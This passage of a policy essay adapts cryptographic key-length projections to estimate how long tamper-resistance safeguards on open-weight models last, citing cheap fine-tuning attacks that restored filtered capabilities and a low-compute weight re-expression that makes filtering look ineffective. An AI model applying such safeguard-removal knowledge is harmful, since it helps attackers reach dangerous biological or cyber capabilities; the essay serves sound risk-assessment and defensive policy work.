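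| Halving time of factoring work, r | 18 months | methods part of d | under 8 months at 3 a year |
| Doubling time of budgets, b | 10 years | g | 10 years, or 1.07 a year (borrowed) |
| Cost of the 1999 factorisation | 10^4 Mips Years | cheapest known attack on the model | unknown for most models |

The match is weakest in the second row. A model developer has no anchor like DES, since there is no old model that everyone agrees was hard enough to misuse until a certain year. The developer therefore has to estimate B directly, which Lenstra and Verheul designed their method to avoid.

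### A $10,000 attacker

With a fixed budget (g = 1), the three-year requirement is

$10,000 × 1.4³ = $10,000 × 2.74 ≈ $27,000

at the lower rate, and

$10,000 × 4.2³ = $10,000 × 74.1 ≈ $740,000

at the higher one. Longer lifetimes pull the two results much further apart.

| Protection lifetime | Multiplier at 1.4 a year | Required cost | Multiplier at 4.2 a year | Required cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
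| 3 years | 2.7 | $27,000 | 74 | $740,000 |
| 5 years | 5.4 | $54,000 | 1,300 | $13 million |
| 10 years | 29 | $290,000 | 1.7 million | $17 billion |

If budgets double every ten years, the three-year figures rise by 23%, to about $34,000 and $910,000. As in cryptography, budget growth matters much less than the other terms.

Known barriers are low by this standard. The essay starts from the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which used about $200 of computing, and concludes that a $200 barrier would have to be over a hundred times higher to last three years, even at the lower rate. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the reported computing time covered four training runs, and put the price of one run at about $50. Since the attack failed, circumventing the filtering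 may cost more than either figure.

The rule can also be turned round to find how long a given barrier lasts:

T = log(C₀ / B) / log(d × g)

Suppose the circumvention cost of gpt-oss was $1 million when OpenAI released it in August 2025. That is the least that OpenAI's testers assumed their attacker could spend. If the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, an attacker with $10,000 could afford it after 13.7 years, in 2039. If it falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the same attacker could afford it after 3.2 years, in late 2028.

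An error in B changes the required cost by the same factor whatever the lifetime, but an error in d compounds each year. Even for hardware, the best-measured part, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year gives a ten-year multiplier of 22 to 159.

### Bits per year

Cryptographers would express these rates in bits a year, which is the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. A factor of 1.4 is 0.49 bits a year, and 4.2 is 2.07. Lenstra and Verheul's rates are 0.77 for symmetric ciphers and 1.43 for RSA, but those include 0.1 for growing budgets. Adding the same 0.1 to the rates for models gives 0.59 and 2.17.

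If hardware improves but methods don't, an attacker gains on an open-weight model more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul expected attackers to gain on a cipher, because they assumed computing costs would fall faster than they do now. If methods also improve threefold each year, the attacker gains about 50% more bits than against RSA.

The two model rates are also further apart than the forecasts for symmetric ciphers and RSA. After ten years, the model rates differ by 16 bits, a factor of about 59,000, while the cipher and RSA forecasts differ by less than seven bits, a factor of about 100. The projection for a model therefore depends mostly on the assumption about attack methods, which is the term Lenstra and Verheul overestimated most. The yearly factor of 3 for attack methods, included in the 4.2 rate, could be just as much of an overestimate, and nobody has a record of attacks on fixed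 weights comparable to the one Lenstra and Verheul had for factoring.

### When one rate is not enough

A single value of d treats the whole circumvention cost as if it fell together. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $20,000 is computing and $80,000 is training data and expert time. If d is 4.2 for everything, the cost falls to about $1,350 in three years. If it applies only to the computing, that part falls to $270 and the attack still costs slightly more than $80,000. The rule is safer with each part projected separately:

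C_computing / d₁^T + C_labour / d₂^T + C_data / d₃^T > B × g^T

Key search needs very little labour and no special data, so Lenstra and Verheul could ignore the last two terms. For a model, they may be most of the cost. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* identifies help with removing safeguards from open-weight biology models as one way AI agents add to the risk. In the example, an agent that could do all the expert work and find the data would remove nearly the whole barrier in the year it appeared.

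Elicitation methods also tend to improve in jumps. One way to allow for this is to use a yearly rate for hardware alone and multiply the result by a fixed security margin. A hundredfold margin matches the largest saving that Gundlach and colleagues found from a better scaffold. For the $10,000 attacker, it gives $2.7 million for three years and $29 million for ten, compared with $740,000 and $17 billion at the 4.2 rate. The fixed margin is therefore stricter over three years and far more lenient over ten. It seems more believable for long lifetimes, because the gains from new methods on any one set of weights probably run out. But there is no specific evidence that 100 is the right number, and no margin would cover a jump from having no known method to having one that costs a few hundred dollars.

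### A table of attackers

The table below takes five attackers and their budgets from ECRYPT's table, holds the budgets fixed, and lists the circumvention cost needed against each attacker instead of a key length. The first figure in each range assumes that costs fall by a factor of 1.4 each year, and the second assumes a factor of 4.2.

| Attacker | Budget | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
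| Hobbyist | $400 | $560 to $1,700 | $1,100 to $30,000 | $12,000 to $680 million |
| Small organisation | $10,000 | $14,000 to $42,000 | $27,000 to $740,000 | $290,000 to $17 billion |
| Medium organisation | $300,000 | $420,000 to $1.3 million | $820,000 to $22 million | $8.7 million to $510 billion |
| Large organisation | $10 million | $14 million to $42 million | $27 million to $740 million | $290 million to $17 trillion |
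| Intelligence agency | $300 million | $420 million to $1.3 billion | $820 million to $22 billion | $8.7 billion to $510 trillion |

Which row matters depends on the harm. *Tamper resistance is a moving target* points out that someone planning a biological attack also has to pay for laboratory work, and that anyone who can afford that may not be deterred by another $10,000 for the model. The bottom rows are therefore the ones that matter for that threat. A cyberattack needs little besides the model and computers to run it on, so a developer has to consider the top rows as well.

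For attackers who use computing they don't pay for, such as a criminal with malware or an employee with access to idle GPUs, B should be the market price of that computing.

The largest figures in the ten-year column are impossible to meet. No developer could build a $17 trillion barrier into a model that cost $100 million to train, because the attacker could train another model for much less.

### The retraining ceiling

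An attacker never needs to spend more on circumvention than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch. That training cost is therefore a ceiling on C₀, and it also falls every year.

The essay's example is Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes instead of text. Its developers left some virus genomes out of the training data as a precaution. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and the essay estimates that Evo 2 cost about $10 million to train. The table shows how long the barrier would last if a perfect safeguard made recovering the missing capability as expensive as training the whole model again.

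| Yearly fall in retraining cost | Time to $100,000 | Time to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (hardware only) | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
| 4.2 times (hardware and methods) | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 15 times (newer estimates of both) | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

The essay gives about four and six years for the middle row, slightly longer than its own rate implies. The last row combines Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49 with Ho's best guess of 10 for training methods.

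The ceiling, unlike the barrier, should include progress in training methods, because the attacker is training a new model. The estimates of that progress come from language models, so they may not fit a model of genomes. If they do, even a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for two and a half to five years. Such a safeguard on a model that cost ten times as much to train would last less than two years longer at either of the faster rates.

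Existing barriers are far below the ceiling. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that less than an hour of work on one GPU restored a capability that filtering was meant to remove from the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

Maiwald and colleagues provide enough detail to compare barrier and ceiling directly. They trained models of proteins with up to 3 billion parameters, leaving virus proteins out of the training data, and then measured how much further training brought the models level with unfiltered ones. The largest model needed between 14 and 24 billion billion operations, or $47 to $79 of GPU time. It had originally trained on about 315 billion tokens, so by the standard approximation its training took

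6 × 3 × 10^9 × 3.15 × 10^11 ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 operations

Undoing the filter therefore took at most 0.4% of the computing used in the original training. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, retraining this model from scratch would cost about $19,000. Cheaper hardware alone would bring that below $10,000 in less than two years, so no safeguard could have kept the capability from an attacker with $10,000 for three years. These tests measure predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also left out the cost of collecting the data because most of it is already public.

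The highest barrier a developer could achieve may be well below the retraining cost. As the essay notes, full training covers much that an attacker doesn't need, while an attacker who starts from the released weights can train on the missing subject alone. But the price of computing understates what retraining involves, because the attacker also needs the original recipe or the skill to work one out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio have built a test of whether coding agents can reconstruct biological models from limited published information. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI expects the agents to get better at this, which would bring the real ceiling on the barrier closer to the price of computing.

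### How long should protection last?

The owner of encrypted data can usually say how long the secret will matter, but a model's capabilities have no obvious expiry date. There are at least three ways to choose T.

The strictest standard would require protection for as long as copies exist, which, as Özcan and colleagues observe, could be indefinitely. The required cost would then grow without limit while the ceiling falls, so no release could pass. This standard would amount to a ban on releasing any model whose weights contain a dangerous capability or could cheaply acquire one.

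A developer could instead protect the model until someone else releases one that is just as capable and no harder to misuse. After that, an attacker gains nothing from breaking the first model's safeguards. This period may be short. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety tests.

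The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long a new capability stays out of public hands. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 on its combined capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago closed models first reached the scores of two recent open ones. As of 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

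The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model scored about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

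The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models* analysed 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate. A developer making a claim about one dangerous capability should use the lag for that capability, measured on private questions if possible.

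If T is four months, stopping an attacker with $10,000 requires a barrier of only $11,000 to $16,000. At ten months the range is $13,000 to $33,000. These figures differ from the $17 billion for ten years at the higher rate only because the lifetime is shorter.

These lags describe the time from the first closed model to the first open one. A developer who releases weights at the frontier might stay ahead of other open models for about that long. A developer whose open model already trails the frontier would probably have less time, because other open models are likely to be close behind. A successor makes the old model irrelevant only if it also has the dangerous capability. If every developer filtered the same material out of its training data, the more capable successors that appeared every few months would not give an attacker what the filters had removed.

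A short lifetime of this kind supports only a narrow claim, such as OpenAI's claim that releasing gpt-oss adds little to what attackers can already get. No developer has to build a lasting barrier if each relies on the next developer to make its own barrier irrelevant.

The remaining choice is to protect the model until society has other defences against the harm. *Tamper resistance is a moving target* treats safeguards as a way to buy this time. It uses three years as an example but leaves open how long the defences would take. Özcan and colleagues suggest defences such as stronger cybersecurity for power grids and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders. Changes like these can be slow. Even the switch to post-quantum cryptography, which has published standards and official deadlines, could take 10 to 20 years. If defences against AI misuse took ten years, stopping an attacker with $10,000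 would require a barrier of $290,000, even at the lower rate.

This last choice is the best basis for a claim that a release is safe, because the projection then runs until the danger ends. It is also the hardest to estimate, since the developer has to forecast what governments, hospitals and laboratories will do. A developer could reasonably use the date of a likely successor instead, but should then say that the claim is only about how much danger the release adds.

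### Testing against a later attacker

The rule requires a circumvention cost, which testers can estimate only by attacking the model. They can match an attacker's cheaper future hardware by spending more now. At the lower rate, $27,000 today buys about as much computing as $10,000 will in three years, and $290,000 buys about as much as $10,000 will in ten years. If OpenAI's testers used even $1 million of computing on gpt-oss, an attacker with $10,000 won't be able to afford that much for more than 13 years at the lower rate.

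A tester learns more by running the same attack at several budgets, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30 times the attacker's current one. If the dangerous capability stays flat, cheaper computing probably won't change the result for some time. If it rises steadily, the tester can estimate how much computing would push it past the danger threshold and when an attacker could afford that much.

But spending $740,000 on today's attack doesn't simulate the better methods that the 4.2 rate allows for. In 2021, for example, no amount of extra computing on ordinary prompts would have let GPT-J use a calculator.

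*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. Two models can give the same answers to every question but respond differently to further training, because their weights represent the same behaviour in different ways. The paper reports that changing this representation takes few resources and can make an unfiltered model look as resistant as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered one. It concludes that their result is an artefact of how they represented the model. If that is right, an attacker might be able to re-express a filtered model in a form that learns quickly. A tester who only ran the original attack for longer would then overestimate the barrier, and the test would not reveal the error.

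Testing a model with many different attacks helps more than testing it with one very large one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly suggests training tamper-resistant models against a more varied set of attacks. Several independent teams with different ideas would probably come closer to a future attacker than one team with several times the money, but they would still be limited to today's ideas, so the security margin has to cover attacks that no one has thought of yet.

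### Retesting old releases

The projection is missing one number, the rate at which attack methods improve against fixed weights. Researchers could measure it by attacking the same models every year with the best methods available at the time. The RSA challenge numbers provide fixed targets of this kind for factoring.

Each test would record the fewest operations needed to bring a model up to a set level of some capability. It would count operations rather than dollars because the formula already includes cheaper hardware. If the work needed for one model fell from 10^20 operations to 10^18 in four years, methods would have improved by a factor of 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, a year. The individual results would also show whether the gain came steadily or in one jump, which a developer needs to know to choose between a yearly rate and a fixed margin.

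Researchers could get a first estimate without waiting years by taking an open model from 2021 and attacking it using only methods published by the end of 2021, then only those published by the end of 2022, and so on. Hindsight would distort the result somewhat, because people who know which methods succeeded will apply even the early ones more skilfully. Measuring the rate this way would still be better than borrowing it from the training of new models.

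SecureBio has begun repeatedly testing models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts to see how their refusals change after release (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company may have caused such a change. A yearly test of old open weights would be easier to interpret, because if nobody has altered the downloaded file, any lasting change in what testers can extract has to come from their methods.

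It would also need rules that factoring did not, because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying two numbers. To check that an attack has restored a capability, the organisers need private questions, so that the attacker cannot train a model on the answers, and an agreed threshold at which the capability counts as restored. Hossain and colleagues note that there is no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance, and they built TamperBench partly to provide one. Results from different years are comparable only if the models, questions and threshold stay the same.

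A public contest to recover dangerous capabilities would be dangerous, which is why Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, filtered data and training code. A contest could use a harmless subject instead. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did the same and measured how much medical text it took to restore the knowledge. Attackers could compete to reduce that amount each year without helping anyone build a weapon. The yearly rate of decline would apply to dangerous subjects only if the same methods work about as well on them. For some of those subjects, good training data is much harder to find than medical papers.

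## Where does the comparison fail, and what can replace a longer key?

Key-length projections are useful because a cryptographer who expects a key to be too weak by 2040 can choose a longer one. The comparison's main weakness is that a model developer has no cheap, reliable way to raise the circumvention cost. A model's resistance is also harder to measure than a key's, and that resistance may not matter if attackers have other routes or face bigger obstacles. In place of a longer key, developers can release models in stages, put dates on their safety claims, retest old models and warn the people who build other defences, although none of these measures changes copies that people have already downloaded.

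### No cheap extra bits

Adding twenty bits to a symmetric key makes it a million times harder to find, and the user barely notices. By contrast, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack take more work.

Model size might offer some control. The essay that supplied the yearly rates of 1.4 and 4.2 also proposes a relation between a model's size and its circumvention cost:

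C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

- C is the circumvention cost of a model with N parameters.
- C₀ is the cost measured on a smaller model with N₀ parameters.
- k is the scaling exponent.

A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to break if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2. The table shows the k needed to keep an attacker with $10,000 out for three years, which takes a barrier of $27,000 at the lower rate or $740,000 at the higher one.

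| Cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, lower rate | 70 billion, higher rate | 700 billion, lower rate | 700 billion, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The first row starts from the $200 attack that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. An exponent above 2 could not continue indefinitely, because the cost of circumvention cannot exceed the cost of retraining. Developers who follow the usual recipe increase training data in proportion to model size, so training costs grow roughly as the square of the size. A circumvention cost that grew faster would eventually reach that limit.

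The essay's author knew of no published measurements of k. Two studies from 2026 give a first indication, and both use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data of four models. In a second version of each model, they added *suppression*, which means that after every 50 ordinary training steps they made one adjustment that worsened the model's predictions of medical text. They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one.

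| Parameters | Tokens needed, filtering alone | Tokens needed, filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

The computation per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which adds 1 to the exponent. With suppression, comparing the smallest and largest models gives

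k = 1 + log(2.09/0.39) / log(1,030/113) ≈ 1.76

For filtering alone, k is about 0.88. Both values are rough because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest one.

It is encouraging that the cost of an attack grows with model size to the power 1.76, but the starting cost is very low. The attack on the largest suppressed model takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, or 13 cents of computing at $3.50 per GPU-hour. If the trend continued to 700 billion parameters, the cost would reach about $12,000, less than half the $27,000 needed. With filtering alone, it would be about $2. Both estimates extrapolate 680-fold in model size from models that span only a ninefold range, so they mainly show how much better the defences would have to become.

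Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more medical ability from larger models. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. But larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover that ability, which implies that k is below 2.

Suppression strength is the closest thing yet to a setting that a developer can turn up as a cryptographer lengthens a key. Glarou and Jaggi found that stronger suppression at first made the attack harder with little harm to the model's other abilities, but past a certain point the gain levelled off and the harm grew. In their largest model, suppression made the attack 20 times as long as filtering alone did, a gain of a little over four bits. Adding five bits to a key gives a larger gain, and a cryptographer can keep adding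 bits.

Another drawback of making a model larger is that a successful attacker usually gains more capability, whereas a longer key still protects the same secret. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with and without safeguards widens with size.

A developer who can't raise the barrier can still use the projection. Cryptographers use it to choose a key length, while a model developer can measure the barrier of a finished model, calculate how long it would last, and keep the weights private if that time is too short. Users of DES similarly couldn't lengthen its 56-bit key, but they could work out when to stop relying on it.

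### Capability comes in degrees

An attacker either has the right key or doesn't, whereas a model can recover part of a dangerous skill, which testers usually measure by proxy.

Whether an attack appears to have succeeded can depend on the proxy used to measure it. After training on text equal to 0.01% of its original training data, the largest suppressed model in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model. After eight times as much text, it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, so by that measure the suppression was still having an effect.

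A model's circumvention cost depends on the level of capability an attacker wants, so a developer can give a separate cost for each level instead of a single figure. For example, it might take $500 of further training to bring a model up to a novice's score on a written test and $50,000 to make it complete a practical task unaided. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, provides a framework for setting these levels. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers for the main large-scale risks, including at least one that the model has not reached.

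Cost estimates for each tier would make the claim clearer, but they would not measure how much harm each tier makes possible. A partly restored skill might be useless to a novice but still provide what an expert was missing.

### Decades of attacks and a few rounds of tests

Anyone has been free to try to break RSA since 1977, and each failed attempt adds to the evidence about the same mathematical problem. For a new model, testers have only the time between the end of training and release to gather such evidence, and evidence about the previous model may not apply.

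*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The paper also reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

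Like AI developers, cryptographers can't prove that their systems are safe. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and people trust RSA because many capable people have tried to find a fast method and failed. Cryptographers have more evidence than AI developers, who could collect more by testing safeguard methods for years before relying on them. Researchers could apply one filtering method to many models, using harmless subjects, and invite others to attack the results. A developer could then choose a method with a long test record, even for a new model.

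Recent work on filtering shows why such a record matters. O'Brien and colleagues published their result in August 2025, and *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged it fourteen months later. After a low-compute change to how its weights were represented, the filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the questions used to train it, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On new questions the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 60%, so some resistance may remain, although three runs of each attack are too few to be sure. The correction would have come too late for a developer who had already relied on the 2025 result to publish a dangerous model.

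Even a good record for a method would not perfectly predict how well it works on other datasets and models. The same filter may miss more in another dataset, and a larger model may learn more from what the filter misses.

### Marginal risk

The danger of releasing a model depends partly on what else attackers can use, whereas a patient's medical record stays sensitive whatever anyone else publishes. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. OpenAI relied on this idea when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models.

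Tse and colleagues would match the amount of testing to a model's marginal risk. A release that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive tests, outside audits and continued monitoring, while one far below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

The existence of an alternative model justifies a release only if the alternative is equally available to attackers and the harm would happen without the release. A closed model of similar ability is not equally available, because its developer can filter requests and ban users. A better open model released a year later doesn't justify the harm attackers could do with the first one during that year.

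Critics also doubt that developers can measure marginal risk well. Zhang notes that a comparison needs an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with the alternatives. *Open Technical Problems* says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

Small increases can also add up across releases, as OpenAI's testers acknowledged. If each new open model cut the cost of the cheapest route to some dangerous capability by 20%, a capability that cost $1 million would cost about $107,000 after ten releases and about $12,000 after twenty. Every developer could still truthfully say that its own release changed little. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether such cumulative changes call for a stricter release threshold. Measuring every release against what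 attackers could do on one fixed date would make the cumulative change easier to see.

The European code applies similar reasoning to theft. It exempts developers from its commitment on protecting a model's weights if a more capable open-weight model exists. The exemption makes sense when the open model is better at everything. If the open model is better in general but its developer filtered out dangerous material, thieves might still prefer the weaker, unfiltered model.

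### Obstacles other than computing

Suppose the laboratory work and materials for a biological attack cost $200,000 and removing a model's safeguards costs $10,000. The safeguards add 5% to the cost of the attack and stop only attackers whose budgets fall between $200,000 and $210,000. We could learn very little about such an attack from a careful projection of computing costs.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A group can therefore be rich but know little about the field. Such a group could easily pay $10,000 to remove a safeguard, and the model might then provide knowledge that the group couldn't get by hiring an expert without attracting attention. A model that lacked the knowledge might stop the group. The projection is more informative for cyberattacks,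 which have fewer requirements besides money.

Like the circumvention cost, the figures in key-length tables cover only one part of an attack. They give the cost of finding a key by computation, but an attacker may find it cheaper to steal the key or bribe someone who has it.

People can make the other parts of an attack more expensive even after a model is released. DNA suppliers can screen orders, and software companies can fix the flaws that a model might exploit. These measures work even against someone who downloaded the weights years earlier, which makes them the nearest substitute for a longer key. Tse and colleagues therefore include society's resilience in their release threshold, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one. Developers' own measures mostly provide time to build these defences.

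### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, the developer first gives a small group access to the model on its own servers, then widens access, and publishes the weights last. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, the company first had selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then broadened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

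In the early stages of a release, a developer can let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. *Open Technical Problems* suggests leaving the customers' training data largely unrestricted, so that the developer sees realistic misuse before the weights are public. A developer can also publish part of a model and keep the remaining layers on a server. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how the cost of doing so depends on how much of the model is hidden. Encryption that would let people use a model without seeing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which are far smaller than the ones that cause concern.

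Delaying release by a year prevents a year of attacks on the weights and lets the developer test the model against that year's new attack methods while it can still cancel the release. The delay does not make attacks in later years any harder. An attacker in 2030 faces the same weights and the same computing prices whether the developer published in 2026 or 2027.

These benefits end when the weights go online, and copies can spread quickly. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from one website.

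### Claims with an expiry date

A developer can withdraw a claim about a published model, much as NIST changes an algorithm's status from acceptable to disallowed. A dated inability claim would name the capability, the attacker, the attacks testers tried, and the last day anyone should rely on the result. For gpt-oss and attackers with $10,000, the earlier calculation at the higher rate would put that day in late 2028.

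Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing begins, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise, a developer whose model failed against a skilled attacker could retest it against a weaker attacker and report a success.

When a claim expires, the developer can retest the model and renew the claim, or announce that it no longer holds. An announcement warns hospitals, DNA suppliers and software companies to stop counting on the model's limitations, and gives websites a reason to stop hosting the file.

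### Triggers and warning time

A developer shouldn't wait for the expiry date to retest if someone publishes a much better attack first. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests when a developer changes the training data, later training, design, tools or form of release. These triggers suit new versions, but for weights that are already public, the important changes happen outside the model, such as a new fine-tuning method, a newly published dataset or an AI agent that can do an expert's part of the work. A developer could promise to retest within a month if a published attack cut the computation needed to attack any similar model by a factor of ten.

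Defenders also need to hear about a problem before attackers can afford to exploit it. With a fixed attacker budget, the cost at which a developer should raise the alarm is

A = B × d^(w + i)

- A is the alarm level, in dollars.
- B is the attacker's budget.
- d is the factor by which the circumvention cost falls each year.
- w is the number of years' warning that defenders need.
- i is the number of years between tests.

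The interval between tests matters because the cost may fall below the alarm level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If the attacker has $10,000, defenders need two years to build defences and the developer tests once a year, the alarm level is $27,000 at the lower rate and $740,000 at the higher one. If the defences take ten years to build, it rises to $405,000 or $72 billion. If a model's circumvention cost is already below the alarm level on release day, defenders have to start work before the release, just as a migration under Mosca's inequality can have to begin years before an attack exists.

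The calculation assumes a steady decline, and even frequent tests give no warning of a sudden jump.

| Measure | Use before the weights are public | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | finds problems while the developer can still cancel | none |
| Dated claim | makes the developer state how long the barrier should last | none on the file; tells others when to stop relying on it |
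| Retesting after a trigger | can stop or postpone the release | none on the file; reveals when the risk has changed |
| Early warning | gives defenders a head start | helps defenders make attacks harder |
| Halting downloads | not needed | none, though it slows further spread |

### Policy on the period after release

Current policy proposals for open-weight models focus on the decision to release. Özcan and colleagues propose tying a model's degree of openness to its demonstrated safety and investing in public preparedness. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers could publish green models with basic monitoring, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. If a published model later turns out to be red, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

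Developers can't watch how people use downloaded weights, so Tse and colleagues suggest indirect evidence. Developers can study abuse of similar closed models, examine publicly shared modified versions, and exchange warnings. Hosting websites could check who downloads a model, but modified copies that people upload again don't reliably keep the original restrictions on use.

The European code has more detailed requirements for the period after release. It covers *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The underlying rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a 2025 notice from the technology-law society SCL.

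Companies that sign the code must keep collecting information about a model's abilities and effects after release. Suggested methods include rewarding people who report flaws and searching software repositories, known malware and public forums. Companies must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an accepted reference model. Publishing the weights is one way to provide this access.

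Each company must check at least every 12 months whether its whole approach to risk is still adequate, and sooner if it has reason to think that its safeguards have become much less effective. A new attack on weights that are already public would count as such a reason. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the full risk process also applies before a significant update to a model, but with an open model, someone outside the company may make the significant change.

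The code also has a counterpart to the cryptographer's security margin. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, capabilities its tests missed, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Its report on the model must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. This is close to a dated claim, although the European Commission's text doesn't require a date.

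If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must take measures that can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. For open weights, withdrawal means only that the company stops distributing the file. Özcan and colleagues report that, because misuse is difficult to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users.

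The rules will also need revision. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the chairs of the drafting groups recommend regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. At the higher rate of decline, the circumvention cost of a published model would fall by a factor of about 18 in those two years.
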